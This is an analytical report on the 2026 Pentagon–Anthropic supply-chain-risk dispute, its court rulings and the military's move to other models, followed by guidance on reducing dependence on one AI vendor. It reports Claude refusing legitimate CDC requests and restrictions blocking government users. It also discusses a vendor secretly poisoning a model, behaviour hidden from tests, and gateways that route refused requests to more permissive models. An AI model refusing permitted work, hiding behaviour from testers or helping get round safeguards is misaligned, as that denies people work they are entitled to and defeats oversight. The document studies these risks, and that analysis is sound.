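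| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. |
| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page memo on the risk. |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal designation. |
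| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice of it. Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a contract. |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington. |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the orders before it. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law. |
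| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic. |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon. |

The California court found it hard to believe that the Pentagon feared a company it had just threatened to treat as essential to national security. These positions are less contradictory for a customer that depends on one supplier, because it both needs the product and fears losing it. But the designation rested on a different fear, that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with that fear, because a new contract would not prevent sabotage.

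### The Pentagon's case

A military cannot easily plan an operation around a tool if the supplier may object halfway through. Michael testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer facing incoming missiles may not have time for that call, and it is not obvious that an executive who cannot see the classified intelligence should decide.

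Even a prohibition that sounds clear needs interpretation. If an officer approves an area and a type of vehicle, and a drone then chooses which vehicle to hit, lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that is autonomous warfare. The Pentagon feared that such an argument would start during a battle. It pointed to a case in which an Anthropic executive had raised a concern with a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nothing in the record shows that the company tried to stop the use.

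The accountability argument is stronger, because it does not depend on any incident. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can prohibit autonomous weapons, but neither can easily change a company's terms of service. If several vendors each set their own limits, the military would have to follow several private codes that no legislature had approved. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer of the institute said in a statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

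### Anthropic's case

Anthropic mostly argued that Claude could not do the two prohibited tasks safely. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Language models make mistakes, as the trials described earlier show, and in an autonomous attack nobody can catch a mistake before it kills someone. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for a purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

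Amodei believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person that its staff would never have time to combine, but a model could combine such records for millions of people. If the law does not restrict this, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives little protection.

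Anthropic could also point out that the restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon gave the company a high-level security clearance, and that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over the terms themselves. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. This is the best reply to the argument from accountability, because a government that can buy elsewhere loses only one supplier's services. Hegseth himself told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

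The reply is weaker once a customer depends on the product. The Pentagon was free to leave, but doing so took more than six months. During that time, a disagreement over two sentences in a policy could affect work unrelated to autonomous weapons or surveillance. If the same systems had already included a second model, the Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms in January without an emergency. Anthropic would also have had less influence over what the Pentagon did.

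### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The evidence before the California court did not support the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the model did not change by itself, and Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. Claude Gov included software that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything.

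A new version of Claude could reach the Pentagon only as a complete replacement that had first passed the Pentagon's tests. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, which were purely contractual, and might never have learned of a breach.

These facts weaken both sides' positions. The main fear expressed in the memo was unfounded, but the prohibitions protected people only if officials chose to follow them. If Anthropic had discovered a violation, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but it could not have prevented the strike or the search.

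The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, so their argument rested on distrust of the company.

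Testing might not reveal a harmful behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden. The court rejected this concern for the models in use, because the Pentagon offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate and its audit had apparently found nothing. The concern has some support in general, since models can show signs of recognising a test, as discussed earlier, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

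Some limits do stay in a deployed model, because the developer trains them in. The federal appeals court in Washington emphasised these in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). For instance, Claude will not help make biological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains it to follow general principles that the company wrote. The court noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". These occasions presumably include the CDC refusals described in the previous section, although those involved the commercial version and not Claude Gov. A model may therefore refuse some of a customer's tasks even if the vendor cannot switch it off.

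### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes. Both let it exclude a supplier to reduce a "supply chain risk", but they define that risk differently and send disputes to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
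| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who heard the case | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, which alone may review such exclusions |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the 2010 law covers covert acts such as hidden code, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a statement that none were available. The Pentagon's own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael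 did so instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic was even harder to defend, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for customer service. Anthropic lost on one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

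The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law more broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under these definitions, neither word requires bad intent. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a vendor whose restrictions block a commander's request can be a supply-chain risk even if it announced the restrictions in advance and had good reasons for them.

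Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce a term the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The term could be as ordinary as a 500-user limit on mapping software, which a company enforces by declining to allow a 501st user.

The wording gives each side some support. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply bad intent, which favours Henderson. But someone can extract data without malice. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, whereas the earlier law used "an adversary", which favours the majority, at least on who can pose a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on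 a dictionary when Congress's own statements suggest it had other threats in mind.

### The same weeks, read differently

The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, under which the government may not punish a company for its speech. The different statutes cannot explain this disagreement. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected and that the government's action had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the action.

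The court majority in Washington found that Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it rejected a term he considered essential, not because of its public statements on AI safety, according to a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic had rejected the term.

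The California court noted that the two restrictions had existed for about two years without causing alarm, and that nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael's memo stated that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo is strong evidence that publicity mattered, because it was meant to justify the designation. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the contract mattered too. If both mattered, the case depends on whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that had refused quietly.

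The rulings differ partly because the courts were judging different actions. The California case included the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which reached far beyond one contract. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain, and it deferred more to the Pentagon on national security.

The courts also disagreed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon made its decision. The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to delay notice in urgent cases, and the majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had informed Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. Judge Lin saw no urgency. She relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier in a case about the Chinese company Hesai. That ruling required the government to give notice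 before labelling a company a security risk, unless it could show a particular need for haste. Hearing from Anthropic earlier might also have helped the Pentagon, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models.

### What each side can do now

Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the government-wide ban and the wider boycott remain unlawful. A defence contractor can presumably use Claude in its work for commercial customers. The California court confirmed that the Pentagon could choose other vendors by lawful means. Neither court required it to buy anything from Anthropic, so even a complete victory for the company would not have put Claude back into the Pentagon's systems.

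Anthropic told the California court that the full set of orders would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and was more concerned about judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

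The litigation continues. The government appealed the California court's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request.

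By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that a rehearing would not be extraordinary.

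### Moving to other models

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Moving the work took much longer. The president's six-month deadline fell on 27 August, and the chief information officer's 180-day deadline on 1 September. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The Pentagon missed its own deadline, though only by weeks, and the California court had suspended some of the orders behind that deadline.

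Michael named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as models that Maven's users had tried. Adding a model to the unclassified GenAI.mil is easier than replacing one in a classified system, where other vendors had built Claude into their products. Those vendors needed to find every place where their software called Claude, connect another model and test the result.

Michael did not say what the 90% measures. If it is a share of systems, the remaining 10% could include a large one. If it is a share of users or requests, the remainder could include many specialised tools that few people use but that are difficult to convert. He did say that all the work on Maven and other Palantir software had moved "months ago".

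Reports followed in October that the military had stopped using Claude, but people who spoke to the BBC gave an account of Maven that conflicted with the officials' account. The accounts may differ because "moved" can mean different things. Palantir could have made another model the default while some older tools still sent requests to Claude, in which case an official and a user could honestly disagree. A list of the models that each part of Maven called on a given date would settle the question.

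The government's break with Anthropic was also less complete than the orders suggest. In April the company offered agencies a new model, Mythos, for defending software against attack. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The judge saw this as further evidence that the government did not fear sabotage. The orders of February and March did not distinguish between looking for flaws in software and supporting a strike, although a defender of the Pentagon could argue that the first is less dangerous.

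The Pentagon could take six months to replace Claude because its copies kept working. Anthropic could not have shut them down, and it had offered to help with the transition. But the military was then relying, during a war, on a model that its leaders had just called an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court. The Pentagon's best answer is that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than keeping it for a few more months. That is plausible, and it shows how dependent the work had become on Claude.

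### Michael's admission

At the September briefing, Michael said it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He presumably meant for classified work, because GenAI.mil had offered Gemini since December. He said relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with an inferior tool.

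This statement is more credible than most official comments on the case because it criticises the Pentagon's own planning. Michael's memo had blamed the danger on Anthropic's hostility, but a second approved model would have left the military much less exposed to any vendor's terms. He proposed having several models, which protects the Pentagon against the loss of one vendor but not against a restriction that all of them adopt. That may be why the Pentagon also insisted on "all lawful uses" in every contract.

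### How well do the new models work?

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he gave no figures. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo against it, so he had a strong interest in describing the change as a success. The comparison may also be unfair. If users compared a new ChatGPT with a Claude version approved before the break, their preference reflected the age of the models more than the quality of the vendors. A faster answer helps an analyst who has minutes to identify a vehicle only if it is as accurate as the slower one.

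Outside experts warned that staff would need retraining and that the new models would make different errors from Claude's. In Maven, for example, a new model might summarise intelligence reports more clearly but leave out a source's doubts more often. Analysts accustomed to Claude's mistakes could miss these omissions. Nobody has published evidence that an error of this kind caused harm during the migration. This is only weakly reassuring, because the work is classified and analysts can't report errors they don't notice.

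The Pentagon has not published what the migration cost. The total would have to include the contractors' expenses, which they may recover through higher prices, and the time staff spent on retesting and training. The trade associations that told the California court about re-engineered products gave no overall figure. The $200 million agreement does not indicate the cost either, because that figure was a maximum for Anthropic's work, and a small tool built into many systems can cost more to remove than it did to buy.

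Performance would be easier to measure. The Pentagon could have tested Claude and its replacements on the same past cases, as the benefits office would when its model changes. It may have done so in secret. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the new models made the military's decisions better or worse.

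## How can an organisation reduce its dependence, and at what cost?

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Claude by approving several models. An organisation can also keep a second model ready without using it, run a model on its own computers, use one that its country has built, or make sure staff can still do the work by hand.

### Five measures

| Measure | Failures it covers | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
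|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor in daily use | One vendor's outage, price rise, new terms or insolvency | A second contract and security review, continual retesting | Faults and errors that both vendors share, more places for data to leak |
| Tested standby | The same, after a delay | Preparation, then regular tests | The same, plus a standby that has stopped working unnoticed |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Withdrawn or changed models, new terms, price rises | Servers and engineers | Hardware faults, loss of key staff, a model that falls behind |
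| Nationally built model | Decisions of foreign vendors and governments | Training, repeated every few years | Imported chips, decisions of the country's own government |
| Manual process kept in practice | Any failure of the AI, including bad decisions | Staff time every day | Most of the workload, because people are slower |

Using a second vendor every day gives the quickest protection. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The benefits office could split its cases evenly between two vendors' models, but two claimants with identical facts might then get different allowances on the same day. The office could avoid this by giving one model all the payslip cases and the other all the self-employed ones, but then neither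 model would have been used on the other's cases.

A standby avoids this problem because only one model handles claims at a time. On the figures used earlier, preparing one would cost the office about €66,000, and losing its only agent overnight would cost €306,000 in staff time. If a standby costs €30,000 a year to maintain and prevents nearly all of that staff cost, the upkeep pays for itself when the chance of suddenly losing the agent is above about 10% a year (30,000 ÷ 306,000). Many offices would put the chance lower, but this calculation leaves out the harm to claimants who wait for their money.

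Deciding cases by hand is the only fallback that works when every model is unavailable or unfit for use. To keep its officials in practice, the office could have them decide 25 of its 500 daily cases this way. At 20 minutes a case instead of three, this adds about seven hours of work a day, which costs about €64,000 a year. If the office picks these cases at random and also runs the agent on them, it can regularly measure the agent's errors. Even with practice, officials would not have time to decide all 500 cases by hand, so the office should settle in advance which claimants come first, such as those with no other income.

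### Buying, building and the options between

*Buy versus Build an LLM* describes several options between buying a model and building one. A government can license a company's base model and train it further on its own data, keep its files in its own database and have a bought model answer questions from them, or work with a company that runs its model inside the country, as France and Germany plan to do with Mistral AI and SAP. These options protect different things. Keeping the files in its own database protects the government's data and makes it easier to change models, but the agent still stops working if the vendor withdraws.

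The framework compares the options on seven dimensions, including sovereignty, cost, security and fit with the country's languages and laws. It does not weight them, so two governments could agree on all the facts and still choose differently. According to its training figures, Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million processor-hours to train. Processor time for two other models in the framework, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, cost about $2 an hour. At that rate, the final training run for Apertus would cost around $12 million. Developers also use computing time for experiments, and according to research cited by Lu and colleagues, the total is 1.2 to 4 times the final run. Computing for Apertus would therefore cost roughly $14 million to $48 million, before salaries and data.

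Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained one of its 70-billion-parameter models in about 76,000 processor-hours, a little over 1% of the figure for Apertus, because it started from Meta's Llama. The project had begun by training small models from scratch, partly to learn how. Its fourth version is smaller than its third because users in Southeast Asia could not easily afford to run the larger one. People who worked on SEA-LION and Apertus helped write the framework, and they advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing model. Their advice is credible because, having built models themselves, they had reason to recommend building.

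A national model can serve languages that commercial vendors neglect, and a foreign company cannot withdraw it. But it has to be replaced regularly, as commercial models do, although an older model may still be good enough for a narrow task such as reading payslips. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its public bodies to use the national model for everything. Lu and colleagues also suggest small early investments, such as test sets in the country's own languages, which would be useful whichever model the government ends up using.

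New York City spent more than $600,000 on its MyCity chatbot before shutting it down. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI services, so it is better evidence of the danger of a poorly tested application than of the danger of building one in-house, though it has been cited as a warning about building. An organisation that buys an application also faces the danger of poor testing.

A single office is more likely to run an open-weight model than to train one. Suppose that two servers, two engineers and electricity cost €400,000 a year, and that a vendor charges €0.20 a case for its model. An office with 500 cases a day would pay the vendor €25,000 over a year of 250 working days. Running its own model would become cheaper at about 8,000 cases a day, if the servers could handle that many. Several agencies could share the servers to reach this volume.

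A small office could instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. If that company fails or raises its prices, another can run the same model. The answers should stay nearly the same, so most of the office's tests and its officials' knowledge of the model's faults still apply. Switching between two vendors' closed models does not offer this advantage. But many of the open-weight models in the framework come from Chinese companies, and some governments will not accept them.

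### How much time does a second vendor save?

A vendor whose service is down 0.5% of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year (0.005 × 8,760 hours). If a second vendor is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at once 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about 13 minutes a year.

Vendors often share a cloud provider or network, so their failures are not independent. Suppose two vendors are each down 0.5% of the time, with 0.2 percentage points from a shared cause and 0.3 points from independent failures. The shared cause takes both down for 17.5 hours a year, and independent failures that happen to overlap add about five minutes.

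| Arrangement | Time without any model in a year |
|---|---|
| One vendor | 44 hours |
| Two vendors, independent failures | 13 minutes |
| Two vendors, 0.2 points of downtime shared | 17.6 hours |
| Three vendors, the same 0.2 points shared | 17.5 hours |
| One vendor and an in-house model that is down 2% of the time, independent failures | 53 minutes |

Adding a third vendor that can fail for the same reason as the others saves only about five minutes of downtime. An in-house model that breaks down four times as often as the vendor's saves much more, provided that it fails independently. An office should therefore check what its suppliers have in common before adding another. Both models may depend on the same login service, or on the office's own internet connection.

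The table's figures hold only if the office can switch vendors instantly. If the 44 hours consist of 11 four-hour outages and a standby takes an hour to start, the office still loses 11 hours a year. The second vendor must also have room for the extra work. According to a market report that Lu and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for models that companies reach through a programming interface. When one of the three fails, many of its customers will probably turn to the other two at once.

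### When different models make the same mistake

A second model can usually take over during an outage, but it is less help with wrong answers, because a wrong answer, unlike an outage, may look normal, and the second model may give the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the finding mentioned earlier, that two models often agree when both are wrong, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The 60% figure applies to 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where random choice would produce 33% agreement. On a second set of tests, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

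Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than expected, even if different companies make them.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On one of them every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. At least some of these matches were due to flawed questions rather than model errors.

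Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper presents this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, which is doubtful because, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

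A second model can still be a useful checker. Suppose the office's agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and a second model also makes 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about one case. But suppose both are wrong in 30 cases and give the same wrong amount in 18 of them. Their amounts then differ in 82 of the agent's 100 errors, and in another 70 cases where only the checker is wrong. An official who spends ten minutes on each of these 152 cases needs about 25 hours and can correct most of the agent's errors.

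The 18 remaining errors are the dangerous ones because the two models' answers match, so the office has no reason to look further. If both models treat four-weekly pay as monthly pay, for example, they calculate the same wrong allowance. A rule in ordinary code that requires a pay period is a better check for that kind of error than a third model. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is a good reason to involve a person.

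Shared errors also distort comparisons between vendors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models better than itself. An office that uses its current model to judge possible replacements could therefore reject the best one. Marking the replacements against officials' own answers to the test cases avoids this bias.

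### Making a switch possible

Portability is the ability to move work to another model without rebuilding the system. Engineers often start with a gateway, software that receives every request and translates it into the format of whichever vendor is in use. The day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the consultancy Gartner published a note, *First Take* (Connaughton, Karalis and colleagues, 2026), which advised all organisations to separate their applications from particular vendors in this way, so that they can switch "with minimal disruption".

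A gateway can send an agent's prompts to a new model, but it cannot make that model interpret "unwilling to pay" as the old one did. If the gateway fails, the organisation also loses access to every model behind it. The gateway holds the access keys for all of these models, which would make it a valuable target for attackers.

The customer therefore needs to own the parts that took longest to develop. If a platform supplier writes the prompts and tests, the contract should give the customer a copy and the right to use them elsewhere. Recording why each instruction exists also helps when changing models. If engineers know that a sentence about four-weekly pay corrects a fault in the old model, they can check whether the new one needs it.

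Logs need to be in a format that other software can read, and the office should copy them to its own storage every month in case the vendor becomes insolvent. It will still need the old logs after it switches models, because claimants can appeal against decisions that the previous model prepared.

The office could test these arrangements twice a year by running a day's cases on the standby and measuring how long it takes to produce the first correct proposal. Engineers who did not build the standby should carry out the switch, since those who did may be away when a real switch is needed. The office might discover an expired access key, a retired model or a prompt that nobody has updated since the rules changed. It should also practise switching back, so that no case gets two decisions.

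Contracts can give an office time to prepare for a switch. If a planned switch takes 12 weeks, as in the earlier example, the office should ask for at least six months' notice before the vendor retires a model, and for the model to stay unchanged until then. It should also ask for continued service while it moves, an export of its data, and proof that the vendor has deleted its own copy. Connaughton and colleagues recommend a right to leave immediately and without penalty if a government labels the vendor a supply-chain risk. That right saves money but doesn't keep the agent running, and a government order may stop the vendor from providing the transition service it promised. A small office will have little power to negotiate these terms unless it buys jointly with other public bodies.

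### Do the rules on outside suppliers reach model vendors?

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their supplier contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use these registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the whole sector. One criterion is how easily firms could replace the supplier, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

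The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The Cloudflare fault described earlier happened on the same day, and Cloudflare was not on the list. Overseers can inspect a designated supplier, demand information from it, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list either. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining.

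For now, oversight reaches these vendors only indirectly. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities can examine Amazon's service. *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) suggests they may also look at the suppliers behind it by checking how Amazon manages its subcontractors. That would give them little say in when Anthropic retires a model. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) suggests that their power over the cloud companies may be limited too, even though the EU's list of critical providers names some European subsidiaries.

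Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can gather information from these companies and make rules for them, but only for services that matter to the whole financial system. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of the nine mainly sells models. Google and Microsoft sell access to language models, but it is unclear whether the regulators will treat that as a critical service.

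The Treasury can designate a company as critical to the financial system even if regulators have not recommended it, though it expects the list of designated companies to stay short (HM Treasury, 2024). The case for adding model vendors is growing. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms used third-party AI (reported in Wraight, 2026). European Central Bank research found that firms that use the same AI provider can share a risk even if they use it for different tasks (described in EconoTimes, 2026). From 2027, UK firms will also have to report more about their suppliers (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). Regulators should then be able to see which model vendors matter most.

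A bank could still lose access to its model even if the supplier were designated. Under both regimes, firms remain responsible for keeping their own operations running, and the British regulators note that designating a supplier does not authorise it (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). Neither regime covers a benefits office, which has to negotiate for itself much of what a bank gets from these rules.

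### Do several vendors create new problems?

A second vendor reduces the risk of an outage but increases the risk of a leak. Work stops only if both vendors fail at once, whereas a breach at either one exposes the files. If each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 4%. An organisation can avoid most of this extra risk by keeping the second vendor on standby, sending it no real files until it is needed, and using redacted cases in rehearsals.

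Security approval also takes a lot of work. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that the head of Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements of secure Pentagon networks, described a "massive increase in demand" after Anthropic's designation. One start-up the military approached had 19 employees. A company that small adds variety, but it could easily run out of money or lose the one engineer who understands the system.

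The objection about testing is weaker, because the largest item in the earlier test plan was the 250 hours officials would need to work out correct answers, and those answers can be reused for every model. Running the cases on a second model costs a few hundred dollars. Officials must also examine the second model's failures and learn how it tends to behave, and repeat this work whenever either vendor changes its model. An office that cannot keep up may be safer using only one model and testing it well.

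A less obvious danger is that buyers drift to the supplier with the fewest restrictions. This could happen without anyone deciding on it, because engineers commonly set a gateway to try a second model when the first returns an error. If the gateway treats a refusal as an error, any request that one vendor's model declines goes automatically to another vendor's, and the whole organisation's limits become those of the most permissive model. An organisation that runs an open-weight model in-house can remove even those limits by training the model not to refuse.

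A vendor that expects to lose contracts over a restriction has a reason to drop it. While Anthropic held to its two restrictions, OpenAI was open to intelligence work and battlefield missions under lawful terms, and xAI's Grok was expanding on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks, according to Connaughton and colleagues. One dispute can't show how strong this pressure is, and Anthropic did keep its restrictions despite serious consequences.

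Switching to a second model after the first refuses a request can bypass a safeguard, but it can also be legitimate. The CDC scientists whose legitimate prompts Claude refused would have benefited from a second model, and a public body may reasonably think that elected officials, not a vendor, should decide what it does. A public body that takes this view needs its own limits. The benefits office could write one usage policy for every model and set the gateway to send refused requests to a named official instead of the next vendor. The official could approve a harmless request within minutes, and the log would record who decided and why.
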